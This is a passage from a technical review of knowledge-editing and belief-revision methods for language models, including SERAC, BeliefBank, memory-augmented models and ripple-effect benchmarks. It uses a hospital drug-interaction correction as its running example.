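A store can also hold only the corrections, leaving the network to answer everything else from its weights. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, built a system of this kind called SERAC. It works as follows:

1. A user writes a correction, such as "Does D interact with B? Yes", into a memory. The original model does not change.
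2. When a question arrives, a small network called the scope classifier estimates how likely each stored correction is to apply to it.
3. If the highest probability is at least 0.5, a second small network receives the question together with that correction and produces the answer.
4. Otherwise, the original model answers as usual.

The classifier has to recognise every question whose answer a correction affects, not only rewordings of the correction. A correction that names Boris Johnson as the UK's prime minister should also change the answer to "True or false: Theresa May is the UK PM", but not the answers to questions that merely look similar. Mitchell and colleagues tested both requirements on T5-large, a model with 770 million parameters, with ten corrections active at once.

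| Method | Correct answers where a correction applies | Answers changed where none applies |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 32.1% | 10.9% |
| MEND | 47.8% | 25.5% |
| Reusing the answer to a similar stored question | 51.5% | 13.2% |
| SERAC's classifier, but the original model reads the correction | 27.8% | 2.7% |
| SERAC | 91.3% | 2.8% |

On easier questions, SERAC handled 75 corrections with almost no loss, while MEND had nearly stopped working by then.

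Deciding whether a correction applies proved harder than applying it. On difficult questions where one did apply, the classifier was right 85.5% of the time, while the second network, given the right correction, answered 98.7% correctly. In a separate fact-checking test, the classifier correctly rejected only 70.6% of claims that resembled a correction but fell outside its scope. Mitchell and colleagues suspect that numbers are especially difficult, since two sentences may differ only in whether they report 105,000 or 111,000 deaths. A hospital could face the same problem, because many of its corrections would differ only in a dose.

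SERAC also uses only one correction per question, so it can't combine two. It may fail to match a request to write P's discharge letter with a stored question about D and B.

Later editors such as GRACE and WISE also have to determine when a stored change applies. In *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, Singh (2026) tested both on GPT-J with 147 facts from CounterFact. WISE gave the corrected answer for 66.7%, even though its check had reported success on 141 of the 147. GRACE never gave it, because its stored keys rarely matched a reworded question. WISE did much better on a newer model, Qwen2.5 7B, where it beat Singh's editor, INLAY.

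Singh then measured how much a perfect classifier could improve the results by running every available action on 1,689 questions from three benchmarks. INLAY can output a stored answer, reason from retrieved text, or ignore its corrections and let the model answer alone. Choosing the best action for each question scored 78.7%, the same as a fixed rule that always used a correction. Ignoring the corrections was never the only action that worked.

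This is because all of these questions asked for the corrected answer, so a classifier that always applied a correction would lose nothing. When Singh hid the relevant correction for half the questions, a perfect classifier gained 4.2 percentage points over the fixed rule.

This means that a high score on such questions is no evidence that an editor can tell when to leave an answer alone, though it does not show that scope classifiers fail. CounterFact's locality prompts do test that ability, as do the similar-looking claims on which SERAC's classifier scored 70.6%. A hospital would need such tests, because a correction about D and B that also changed answers about D and paracetamol could lead doctors to withhold a safe drug.

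### A graph of the model's beliefs

SERAC can correct an error only after a person has noticed it. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) looks for errors by checking a model's answers against one another. Its program queries the model with true-or-false questions and stores each answer with the model's confidence in it. People supply weighted constraints, such as "if X is a bird, then X has wings".

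The program then looks for the set of true and false labels with the lowest total penalty:

minimise λ × (confidence in the answers it reverses) + (weights of the constraints it breaks).

The number λ sets how much weight the program gives the model relative to the constraints. Balancing the two is a weighted MaxSAT problem, for which efficient solvers exist.

Suppose the hospital's model outputs that D is safe with B, with confidence 0.7, and that D slows the breakdown of B in the body, with confidence 0.8. A pharmacist has supplied the constraint that a drug that slows another's breakdown is not safe with it, with weight 0.9. If λ is 1, the penalty is 0.9 for keeping both answers, 0.8 for reversing the answer about breakdown, and 0.7 for reversing the answer about safety. The program picks the smallest penalty and rejects the claim that D is safe with B, so it finds belief 1 without anyone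 reporting it. But if the model's confidence in that claim had been 0.85, the program would have rejected the true statement about breakdown instead.

The program can also include stored beliefs in the input when it asks the model a new question. The model at first answered that a swallow has gills, but changed its answer when the input included its own earlier answer that a swallow is not a fish.

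Kassner and colleagues tested the method on 12,525 simple statements about 85 animals and plants, using 2,612 constraints. The model alone labelled nearly all the true statements as true, but also many false ones, such as "a poodle is a bathroom". Adding the constraints and the reminders raised its F1 score, which penalises both missed truths and accepted falsehoods, from 69.3 to 86.6. In a brief further test, a person corrected about six bad beliefs early on, and the final score rose by two points more than the corrected beliefs alone accounted for.

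Some repairs introduced errors. The model had correctly denied that a rat is a cat, but the program reversed this because rats have tails and catch mice, and several such weak constraints together outweighed a strong one. Like any consistency check, the method also misses false beliefs that don't conflict with any others.

Writing constraints by hand takes a lot of work. Kassner and colleagues suggested asking the model for them instead, though this could add more errors. REFLEX, a 2023 system by several of the same researchers, similarly prompts the model for reasons that bear on each possible answer, links them into a graph, and then resolves the contradictions.

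### Training a model to look facts up

BeliefBank, SERAC and ordinary retrieval all start with a network that has already memorised facts. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, tried to prevent much of this memorisation. They built a limited memory language model (LMLM), called a "large memory" model in some versions of the paper. The network is meant to learn general knowledge, such as that everyone has a mother and a birthplace, and to look up specific facts, such as Napoleon's date of birth and his mother's name.

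Training has three steps:

1. **Annotate the facts.** GPT-4o marked the facts in 1,000 documents. A second model filtered out unsuitable ones, such as facts that the surrounding text did not support. A third model learned from the cleaned examples and annotated the whole training text, about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The facts went into a database as 54.6 million triples.
2. **Insert lookups.** Wherever the training text states one of these facts, the program inserts a query and the value that the database returns. After "Napoleon was born on", for example, the text contains a query for Napoleon's date of birth and the returned date, and then the sentence continues.
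3. **Mask the returned values.** A language model normally learns by predicting every token, and training adjusts the weights to reduce its total error. Here, the error leaves out M, the set of positions that hold returned values:

L = −∑ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over every position t not in M.

A wrong guess at a returned value adds nothing to the training error, so training does not directly adjust the weights to store that value. The error still includes the query and the text that follows the value, so the model learns when to look something up and how to use the result.

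When the finished model writes text, it produces a special token followed by a query, such as one for Napoleon's date of birth. A program finds the stored query closest in meaning, inserts the value stored with it, and lets the model continue. If nothing is similar enough, the program returns no match. Inexact matching handles different wordings but can return the wrong entry. Zhao and colleagues point out that people can at least trace such errors.

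They compared each LMLM with a twin of the same size, trained on the same text without lookups. One test, FactScore, measures the percentage of claims in a generated biography that a trusted source supports. The LMLM with 382 million parameters scored 31.9, meaning roughly two-thirds of its claims lacked support, while its twin scored 14.0. Llama 2 7B, which is about 18 times larger, scored 34.0. On general tests of language understanding, the LMLMs and their twins performed about equally well.

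Ordinary retrieval did better on some tasks. With 355-million-parameter models, it scored 75.8% on T-REx, a test of completing short factual statements, while the LMLM scored 58.7%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that full Wikipedia passages cover more of the facts tested in T-REx. The LMLM did better on biographies, scoring 23.9 against 20.1. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the retrieval system seems to use OpenAI's original GPT-2 instead of the LMLM's twin.

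Turning off the database lowered the 382-million-parameter model's FactScore to 12.8 and its T-REx score from 58.1% to 38.5%, both below its twin's scores of 14.0 and 52.0%. The model's weights therefore seem to hold fewer facts than the twin's, although it could still recall or guess many answers.

### Co-LMLM: lookups without words

Triples restrict what an LMLM can look up. A statement such as "D is safe with B only at a low dose and with daily clotting tests" does not fit easily into a triple. Co-LMLM, which Feldman and colleagues released in July 2026, instead stores short pieces of ordinary text, each linked to its source document.

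When the model needs a fact, it produces a single marker token instead of writing a query in words. A program uses the network's hidden state at that token as the query, finds the stored entry whose embedding (a list of numbers) is most similar, and inserts that entry's text. The search therefore uses embeddings, somewhat as in Drexler's proposal, but people can still read and edit the text it returns.

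To teach the network to form useful queries, a separate model writes a question for each fact in the training text. Let fᵢ be the hidden state at the point where fact i is needed, and qᵢ the hidden state at the end of its question. Alongside ordinary prediction, training minimises

−log [exp(fᵢ·qᵢ/τ) / ∑ₖ exp(fᵢ·qₖ/τ)],

where the sum runs over all the questions in the current batch and τ is a constant. The expression is small when fᵢ is much more similar to its own question than to the others. Training also applies the same formula with f and q swapped.

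The store built from Wikipedia has about 240 million entries, and a larger one that includes web pages has 2.2 billion. For a fair comparison, Feldman and colleagues rebuilt the original LMLM with better training data. With both models at 360 million parameters and trained on Wikipedia, Co-LMLM scored 21.2% on SimpleQA Verified, compared with 5.6% for the rebuilt LMLM, and 34.2 on biographies, compared with 22.9. The two models tied on T-REx.

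The next table compares Co-LMLM with ordinary retrieval, using 360-million-parameter models trained mainly on web pages. The PopQA questions here are about little-known subjects. All scores are percentages.

| System | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA Verified | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 18.6 | 18.9 | 1.3 | 50.5 |
| Standard model with retrieval | 42.5 | 33.9 | 15.3 | 86.4 |
| Co-LMLM | 36.9 | 50.6 | 21.7 | 54.5 |
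| Co-LMLM with retrieval | 48.8 | 51.8 | 27.8 | 86.5 |

Co-LMLM was better on obscure and difficult questions, while retrieval was better on general knowledge and much better on completing statements. Using both gave the highest score on every test, though only by a small margin on T-REx. Co-LMLM's 21.7% on SimpleQA Verified is close to the score of GPT-4o mini and above that of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those older models are far more capable in general, but the benchmark measures how well a model answers factual questions without looking anything up.

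These experiments used very small models, and the design has a practical drawback. The stored lists of numbers come from the network's own hidden states, so after further training the network may no longer match its index. A hospital that fine-tuned Co-LMLM to write its discharge letters might have to rebuild the index afterwards. Feldman and colleagues defer the problem of adapting the model.

### When the weights and the store disagree

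The main objection to hybrids is that a network may answer from its weights even when the correct fact is in its input. Pinter and Elhadad accept that this is a problem for their own recommendation. A claim that appeared often in training may outweigh a retrieved passage, and it can be hard to tell which of the two produced a given phrase. In a test they cite, GPT-3 received up-to-date information for questions about current events and often used it properly, but it also often gave outdated answers. GPT-3 is old, so this result is weak evidence about current models.

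In a more controlled example from SERAC, the classifier selected a correction as usual, but the original model, rather than the specially trained network, read it. Correct answers fell from 91.3% to 27.8%. The original model had learned to answer questions without supporting text, so part of the drop was probably due to a lack of practice in using a passage.

In Singh's 2026 experiments, when each correction was a paragraph of prose, INLAY's search found the right paragraph 98.6% of the time, but the final answer was right only 87.1% of the time. The system therefore got at least 11.5% of the questions wrong despite finding the right text. Some of these failures may be conflicts with the weights and others simple misreadings, so 11.5% is a rough upper limit on how often such conflicts caused errors for this set of corrections.

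Conflict was much rarer in Co-LMLM. Feldman and colleagues examined 100 of its answers to PopQA questions and found 45 errors. In 32 cases the search returned the wrong information, and in 12 the model never looked up the fact it needed. In the remaining case it retrieved the right answer but didn't use it. Masking may help here, because it leaves fewer facts in the weights to conflict with the store. But the sample was small and the subjects were obscure, so even an ordinary model would have had few strong beliefs about them. Belief 1 could be harder to override if many web pages repeated it.

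For Co-LMLM, the more urgent problem is therefore finding the right entry. Forcing a lookup before every answer raised most scores, by up to 9.3 percentage points. On the full set of 1,399 PopQA questions, it corrected 101 wrong answers but made 63 correct ones wrong.

Training can also make an ordinary model rely more on its input. Pinter and Elhadad point to a method that trains the model on passages altered to contradict facts in its weights, so that it learns to separate those facts from the input. INLAY goes further and raises the score of each token in a stored answer until the model outputs that token. This works for a short, fixed answer such as "D interacts with B", but not for a discharge letter, which has no fixed answer.

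A model that follows its input more closely will also follow false input, including entries that an attacker has planted. In the BeliefBank tests, the model correctly answered that a poodle is a dog, then changed its answer when the input included its own earlier wrong answer that a poodle is not a mammal. A hospital assistant that always followed its store would follow the new safety notice about D and B, but it would also have followed the old leaflet for as long as that stayed in the folder.

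## Does a correction reach its consequences?

After a pharmacist corrects belief 1, by whatever method, P is still at risk until her discharge plan changes too. Researchers use the term "ripple effects" for the changes in other facts that should follow from a correction. A good test must check both that these changes have happened and that facts which don't depend on the correction have stayed the same.

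### The RippleEdits tests

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces RippleEdits, a set of such tests built from Wikidata. It contains 4,000 edits, each with about 19 to 27 questions of six kinds. In the invented examples below, an editor corrects the mother of Anna, a novelist, from Beth to Clara.

| Test | Example |
|---|---|
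| Logical generalisation | Anna's siblings are now Clara's other children |
| Compositionality I | The birthplace of Anna's mother is now Clara's birthplace |
| Compositionality II | The mother of the author of Anna's first novel is now Clara |
| Subject aliasing | The answer is also Clara when the question uses Anna's pen name |
| Preservation | If an edit instead gives Anna a second literary prize, she keeps the first |
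| Relation specificity | Anna's own date of birth stays the same |

Cohen and colleagues applied the editing methods ROME, MEMIT and MEND to models with up to 20 billion parameters. They scored each method only on edits that had worked, and only on questions for which the model could already produce the other facts needed. Even so, average scores ranged from 38% to 66%. The methods got at least 86.8% of questions that used an alias right in every setting, but they were far less reliable on logical generalisation. There, ROME on GPT-J scored 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects but only 5.5% for popular ones, which have many more facts attached to them.

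In at least 68% of the failures on related questions that Cohen and colleagues examined, the edited model produced a different wrong answer, unrelated text, or something like "unknown" instead of the old answer. An edit can therefore damage a dependent belief without correcting it.

Cohen and colleagues also tested a much simpler method, which left the weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that". For randomly chosen facts, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model scored 82.5% on average with this method, compared with 48.7% after editing with ROME. The method resembles a hybrid system whose search always finds the right entry.

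### Questions that take several steps

Questions in *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) combine up to four facts, compared with at most two in RippleEdits. For example, if an edit changes the British prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, the model should also change its answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" Most of the 11,086 cases use invented changes. In one case, one edit makes James Watt the creator of the film *WALL-E* and another moves the University of Glasgow to Beijing. The model then has to say where the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator has its headquarters.

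Before editing, GPT-J correctly answered 40.5% of the questions that were paired with invented changes to facts. After editing with ROME, it gave the new correct answer to only 7.4% of them, although it recalled 88.3% of the edited facts when asked directly. With MEMIT, it answered 7.0% of the questions correctly and recalled 96.2% of the edited facts. The question scores are generous, because each question was asked in three wordings and counted as correct if the model answered any one of them correctly.

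Asking the model to write out its intermediate steps raised ROME's score to 19.9%. This suggests that part of the problem is using the new fact without writing it out, since a model that writes "the prime minister is Rishi Sunak" can use that text in the next step. But for real changes in the world, a GPT-J model edited with MEMIT recalled every new fact and still answered only 4.8% of the questions correctly when it wrote out its steps.

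### Measuring the gap against exact probabilities

The consequences tested in these benchmarks follow with certainty, but many real consequences are only probable. Learning that someone studied at a school of architecture makes it likely, but not certain, that she is an architect. Hase and colleagues built an artificial world in which they could calculate how much confidence in such a belief should change.

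They took names and facts from Wikidata and linked ten relations into five pairs. For instance, a person's place of education affected their likely occupation, and their place of birth affected their likely citizenship. They then generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences covering 100,000 facts, and trained a language model with 83 million parameters only on these sentences. The model memorised more than 90% of the facts.

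For comparison, they fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences. This model assigns a probability to each possible fact and updates it as evidence arrives. If *n*ₒ sentences say that subject *s* has relation *r* to object *o*, then

p(o | s, r) = (nₒ + 1) / ∑ⱼ (nⱼ + 1),

where the sum runs over all possible objects. An edit counts as extra sentences, either 1,000 of them or just enough to bring the new fact to a probability of at least 95%. For a dependent fact such as occupation, the model averages over the places where the person may have studied:

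p(occupation | person) = ∑ p(occupation | school) × p(school | person).

One edit changed the school Grace Stone Coates had attended to San Salvador University. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the edit makes San Salvador 95% likely and leaves 5% for her old school. If 60% of San Salvador's graduates are politicians and 10% are film producers, compared with 10% and 70% at the old school, the chance that she is a politician is 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 57.5%. The chance that she is a producer is 13%. In the experiment, her most likely occupation changed from Hollywood producer to politician.

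Hase and colleagues edited the language model with rank-one LoRA. Like ROME, this method adds a rank-one matrix to the weights, but it finds the matrix by ordinary training instead of ROME's formula. They made 5,000 test edits and checked how often the language model's answer matched the most likely answer under the Bayesian model.

| Fact tested | All edits: before | All edits: after | Dependent answer should change: before | Dependent answer should change: after |
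|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 96% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| The dependent fact about the same person | 93% | 76% | 97% | 1% |
| The same relation for someone else | 92% | 91% | 91% | 90% |

When the dependent answer should have changed, the edited model got it right 1% of the time. A model that kept all its old answers would have scored about zero, so the edits had almost no useful effect on these facts. The score across all edits was higher, at 76%, because most edits did not require a new dependent answer.

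The model's small size limits what this result can show. Even before editing, its probabilities for sentences that called a claim true or false broke the rules of logic by 0.40 on average, compared with 0.52 afterwards. It also seems never to have learned what "and", "or" and "not" mean, and an edit can hardly spread through logical connections that a model lacks. Hase and colleagues accept that a larger model might do better. The training text also stated people's occupations directly, so the model could memorise them without learning how education affects occupation.

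The Bayesian standard is also demanding. Under it, Coates's predicted occupation depends only on where she studied. This is correct in the artificial world because its designers made occupations depend on education. In real life, someone who had often read that Coates was a producer might reasonably still believe it after learning that she went to a different university.

### Why a local change need not spread

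The network may retrieve a fact, its reverse and its consequences through different paths. This is why a ROME edit tied to D's key has little effect on a question that mentions only B, such as "Which drugs interact with B?"

*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026) explains why this happens in left-to-right models. Such a model processes a subject's name before the words that follow, so it looks up the fact under the subject and has no matching key for the object. Diffusion models process the whole sentence at once and form a key at whichever name is visible. Their first attention layer also mixes the wording of the relation into the key. When the subject's tokens could attend only to the relation's words in that layer, 84% of the layer's effect remained. Even a reworded question therefore uses a slightly different key in a diffusion model.

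Their editor, Multi-View Edit, hides different parts of one sentence, including the object, some of the relation's words and, for the reverse direction, the subject. It averages the resulting keys and fits one shared value for each direction. They tested it on BAKE, a set of reverse questions from *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (2023). Correct answers rose from 22.4% to 63.2% on the diffusion model LLaDA and from 20.3% to 83.6% on Dream, another diffusion model. Published editors for left-to-right models had gained less than three percentage points. But Multi-View Edit writes the reverse fact into the weights as a second association, so these gains do not show that the network inferred one direction from the other.

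When a model answers a question with several steps without writing out the steps, it tends to work out the first step in earlier layers and the second in later ones. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on GPT-J with questions such as "Which country is the tallest building in the world located in?" An edit might change the first step, which building is tallest, or the second, which country that building is in. If the second fact is stored in an early layer, the model may pass that layer before it has worked out which building to look up.

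| Layers edited | Correct when the edit changes step one | Correct when the edit changes step two | Locality on CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% | 76.3% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% | 65.6% |
| Six layers from 5 to 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% | 17.0% |

Copying the edit into six layers raised the average score from 16.1% to 31.6%. But locality fell to 17% and the text became repetitive, which made the model useless for most purposes. He and colleagues found that the repeated signal overwhelmed other information.

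However, transformers can learn to connect related facts. In *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on the relationships within 1,000 invented families. For half of the families, the training text stated who was whose son or daughter but left out who was whose mother or father. All the models memorised the text perfectly. Those trained with a weak penalty on large weights could not infer who the parents were, but some trained with a stronger penalty did so almost perfectly.

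In the successful model that they examined, the middle layers represented each relation as a matrix *M*. If *s* and *o* are the vectors for two people, the score sᵀMo is high when the relation holds between them. Reversing the order gives the same number,

sᵀMo = oᵀMᵀs,

so the transposed matrix represents the reverse relation. Multiplying two matrices chains two relations, such as "mother" and "husband" to reach "father". When Kim and colleagues edited a model with this structure, the change spread to the reverse fact and to dependent ones. Without the structure, the edit succeeded but did not spread. How well an edit spreads therefore depends partly on how the model learned the facts in the first place. Families with eight tidy relations are a favourable case, though, and a model trained on ordinary medical text may have no such structure for drug interactions.

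### Editors designed to spread changes

Some recent editors try to update the consequences directly. *ChainEdit* (2025) uses logical rules to find related facts that should change and edits those as well. *PropMEND* (2025) trains a second network to produce weight changes that carry over to related facts by themselves. On questions similar to the second network's training examples, a model edited this way answered 76.7% correctly, compared with 38.1% when the new fact was put in the prompt instead. When both the subjects and the relations were new, PropMEND scored 18.3% and the prompt scored 31.7%. The second network seems to have learned how particular kinds of fact depend on one another rather than a general way to spread corrections.

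Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, try to spread wanted changes and prevent unwanted ones at the same time. Their method, JNO, starts with two lists for each edit, one of facts that should change with it and one of facts that should not. For each fact *i* that should change, the program searches for a new value *v*ᵢ that minimises

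∑ −log p(new answer | vᵢ) + α ∑ (1 + dᵢ)‖vᵢ − Wkᵢ‖² + β ∑ sᵢⱼ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖².

The first term favours values that produce the right answers. The second penalises large changes, especially when *d*ᵢ is high, which means the fact's key resembles that of a fact to be preserved. The third keeps the values of two edited facts close together when their keys are close, since a single matrix has difficulty producing very different values from similar keys. If the planned values still wouldn't give the intended answers, the program doesn't make the edit. Otherwise it writes the change using AlphaEdit's method.

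Huang and colleagues compared ten editors on 839 RippleEdits edits about popular subjects. The results below are for Llama 3 8B. The last two columns show how well the edited model kept facts that should not have changed. All scores are percentages.

| Method | Edited fact | Logical generalisation | Multi-step reasoning | Aliases | Other relations kept | Other values kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
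| ROME | 96.3 | 53.8 | 37.3 | 58.2 | 36.1 | 36.1 |
| MEMIT | 95.2 | 58.3 | 38.9 | 61.1 | 43.5 | 37.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 99.2 | 60.5 | 43.2 | 62.6 | 55.7 | 41.4 |
| AlphaEdit with ChainEdit | 98.9 | 62.7 | 47.5 | 67.1 | 55.6 | 47.3 |
| JNO | 96.2 | 72.1 | 58.2 | 73.3 | 72.4 | 63.8 |

JNO was clearly the best at both tasks, though it failed on slightly more of the edits themselves. Removing the second term of its formula lowered the two preservation scores by 16 and 19 points, while removing the third lowered each of the three scores for wanted changes by about 11 points.

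None of these scores measures how far an edit spreads unaided, because Huang and colleagues gave every method the related facts to edit as well. A hospital using JNO would need a list of what follows from "D interacts with B" before it made the correction. A person or a set of rules would have to derive that list, which is much of the work an explicit system does. Even when given the related facts, the best method still got nearly three in ten logical consequences wrong.

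Unwanted changes also remain common. Across five editors on GPT-J, an average of 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same became wrong. Which facts will be affected can be hard to predict. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) found that edits can disturb facts far from the edited one, and that overlap between a model's internal representations of two facts helps predict whether editing one will disturb the other. Its measure of overlap correlated with the observed effects 62.2% more strongly, on average, than an earlier measure based on gradients. A pharmacist who checked only the facts about D and B could therefore miss some of the damage.

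### What an explicit store propagates

A truth maintenance system would always withdraw P's discharge plan if the store held a justification for each step, but never if one were missing.

RippleEdits is not a fair test of such a system, because Cohen and colleagues worked out the correct answers from Wikidata's triples and logical rules they wrote by hand for each relation. A store that contained the same triples and rules would therefore score 100%. Without the rules, it would still answer the two-step questions by looking up Anna's mother and then that person's birthplace. But the triples listing Beth's children as Anna's siblings would stay until someone changed them.

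The Bayesian model in Hase and colleagues' experiment has a similar advantage because it is an explicit system whose designers specified which relations depend on which. A store that labels facts only IN or OUT would do worse on that test because it cannot record that a person's occupation is now more likely to be politician than producer. Staff in real hospitals hold many beliefs about probabilities, such as how likely a patient is to bleed.

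Almeida and Casals point out that AGM does not mark which beliefs in a belief set are derived or where they came from. Better logic cannot replace this missing information, so an engineer who wants a correction to reach its consequences has to add it.

### What a hybrid leaves to the model

A hybrid can retrieve the new fact about D and B, but the language model still has to work out what it means for P. Zhong and colleagues built a simple system of this kind, MeLLo, which keeps corrections in a searchable memory. It handles a question as follows:

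1. The model writes the first smaller question that it needs to answer.
2. It gives a provisional answer from its weights.
3. A search program finds the correction that best matches the smaller question.
4. The model judges whether the correction contradicts its answer, and changes the answer if so.
5. The model writes the next smaller question, and the process repeats until it can give a final answer.

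With GPT-J, MeLLo answered 38.9% of the questions with invented changes, compared with 11.8% for MEMIT when both wrote out their steps. With GPT-3.5, MeLLo reached 52.1%. In these tests, the memory held only the edits for one question. When it held the edits for 3,000 questions, MeLLo's score with GPT-3.5 fell to 30.9%, largely because the search had more chances to return the wrong correction. On real changes, which involve only a few kinds of fact, the score fell much less, from 91.1% to 85.5%.

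A flaw in the benchmark also affected some results with large memories. *DeepEdit* (2024) found that an edit meant for one question could change the correct answer to another question, which left 998 wrong answers in the answer key for the 3,000-question set. Zhong and colleagues corrected the set in September 2024.

Later systems have improved on MeLLo, including *PokeMQA* (2023) and RAE, which retrieves facts from a knowledge graph. *Mitigating Error Accumulation in Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering* (Guo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares them with its own system, Tree of Editing, on the invented changes.

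| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 14B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 4.0% | 0.0% | not tested |
| MeLLo | 30.4% | 33.1% | 45.3% |
| PokeMQA | 34.0% | 36.6% | 38.0% |
| RAE (better version) | 48.3% | 32.9% | 58.7% |
| Tree of Editing | 53.1% | 38.9% | 60.8% |

Every external memory did far better than ROME, but even the best system got about four in ten questions wrong with GPT-4o. Current models would probably do better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024.

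One cause of failure is that an early mistake makes every later step wrong. Guo, Sun and colleagues give the example of a model asked which country the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* comes from. The model first names Mozart as the author. The search then returns an irrelevant statement, that Saint-Exupéry wrote *The Little Prince*. The model wrongly treats this as a correction, replaces Mozart with Saint-Exupéry, and concludes that the answer is France.

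Tree of Editing reduces this risk by trying up to three smaller questions at each step and keeping the two most promising lines of reasoning. A separate, smaller model checks whether a retrieved fact conflicts with an answer, because language models tend to favour information that agrees with their own memory. These changes helped less when Guo, Sun and colleagues put the questions in longer texts, and the score on Llama 3 8B fell from 53.1% to 27.9%.

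### Revising beliefs while reading

Hospital records change repeatedly, so a hybrid must also handle a series of corrections. *AGM-Bench* (2026) tests this with 2,400 artificial scenarios based on the AGM postulates and on related conditions for repeated revision. All seven language models tested usually accepted new information and stayed consistent, but they often changed more than necessary and gave up unrelated beliefs. After several revisions, they also kept using withdrawn information.

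Both errors could harm patients. After reading the safety notice about D and B, an assistant might stop believing that D is safe with paracetamol and withhold a useful painkiller. It might also keep relying on the leaflet after the hospital withdrew it. Models trained to reason at length, such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did better than ordinary chat models on a single revision but got worse faster as revisions accumulated. Both are early reasoning models, so newer ones may not have this weakness.

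*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on puzzles in which a program can compute exactly what the model should believe after each message. In one puzzle, the model receives instrument readings from an electrical circuit and lists the faults that could explain them. If a later message corrects a reading, the model has to rule out some faults and bring back others that it had ruled out because of the false reading.

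Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, failed to update its list correctly in 62.7% of the circuit cases, where a case counted as a failure if the model failed any one of three attempts. Detailed instructions on how to track the evidence did not help. Xu and colleagues then trained the model by rewarding overlap between its list and the correct one, which cut the failure rate to 15.9% on circuit faults absent from its training. In a separate test, larger models had to work out a hidden rule about numbers while ignoring irrelevant text. GPT-5.2 made errors in 20.0% of these cases, DeepSeek-V3.2 in 31.9% and Qwen3.5-Plus in 46.7%.

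De Kleer designed his assumption-based truth maintenance system for tasks like comparing the possible faults in a circuit. Conventional software can do this bookkeeping perfectly once the readings and possible faults are in a formal language. A hybrid could therefore use the language model to translate the hospital's documents into that form and a truth maintenance system to determine which conclusions still hold. Its errors would then come mainly from the translation or from dependencies the model omitted.

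### A comparison of all three approaches

The existing tests do not settle which approach spreads corrections best. Guo, Sun and colleagues compared edited weights with external memories but included no truth maintenance system. AGM-Bench and the circuit puzzles put all the relevant facts in the prompt, so they do not test beliefs a model learned in training.

A direct comparison would start an explicit store, an edited network and a hybrid with the same false beliefs, give them the same corrections, and test them on the same labelled consequences. For a hospital, the corrections could come from real safety notices, and doctors and pharmacists could label what should follow from each one. They would need to do this without looking at the explicit store's rules, because otherwise the store would be tested against its own rules, as it would be on RippleEdits.

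The labels should cover reversed facts, conclusions several steps away, and consequences that become more likely but not certain. They should also cover conclusions that should not change, such as a discharge plan that a haematologist approved for independent reasons. Later, the hospital would withdraw some of the corrections to see whether the old conclusions returned.

Scoring only final answers would give credit for lucky guesses. *PokeMQA* uses a stricter measure that counts an answer only if every intermediate step is right, and the comparison could apply this measure to any system that writes out its steps. The comparison should also count the hours people spend writing rules, listing related facts for an editor, or checking what a hybrid retrieves. An explicit store might get every consequence right and still be impractical if each new drug took a pharmacist a week to enter.

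## Does an edit change a belief or only an answer?

Ripple tests check whether a correction reaches other facts. Whether the edited fact itself has changed is a separate question, because a model can repeat a new answer without using it elsewhere. An edited hospital assistant might tell a pharmacist that D interacts with B, then call the combination safe when a doctor pastes in a line from the old leaflet.

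### Agents, simulators and databases

Hase and colleagues described 12 unsolved problems with model editing in the first version of their paper and 13 in the published version. Several concern whether a language model has beliefs that can be edited. Researchers have compared language models to agents, to simulators of many agents, and to databases, and each comparison implies a different standard for a successful edit.

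A simulator has no single belief about D and B, because beliefs belong only to the speaker it is imitating at the time. An edit request doesn't specify which speaker's belief to change. An edit that fails in a new context may have changed one speaker's belief but not another's, so the hospital would need to test it in every role the assistant plays.

The comparison with an agent fits chatbots better, because developers also train them on human feedback that rewards truthful and consistent answers. Some researchers argue that this is enough for a model to have beliefs of its own. An agent should treat an edit as new information and respond to it rationally, which can include doubting it. Hase and colleagues want a model to accept any correction from people it should trust but to resist false claims from ordinary users. They note that editing tests don't separate the two cases. They also point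 out that a sensible agent would not spend unlimited effort working out the consequences of each new fact.

A database has no aim of its own, so any contradictions in it are the fault of the people who built it. On this view, an edit only has to change the entry. The pharmacist would have to find everything that depends on that entry, without the justifications that a truth maintenance system would record.

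Hase and colleagues think no one knows how closely current models fit each description. This makes a failed edit hard to diagnose. The editing method may be at fault, the model may be unable to keep its beliefs consistent, or the model may be imitating its training text and not trying to be consistent.

Even if a model has beliefs, a few steps of training on "D interacts with B" might not trigger any process for revising them. Such training closely resembles ordinary next-word prediction, which never required the model to revise beliefs as the world changed. However, models sometimes learn more during fine-tuning from sources that have proved informative, which is some evidence that fine-tuning can trigger such a process.

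Confidence adds another difficulty, because a model can express it in two ways. It might give the answer "yes" a probability of 80%, or it might write "yes, I am 80% sure" with a probability of almost 100%. An edit that raises the probability of "yes" to 95% may leave the model's stated confidence unchanged.

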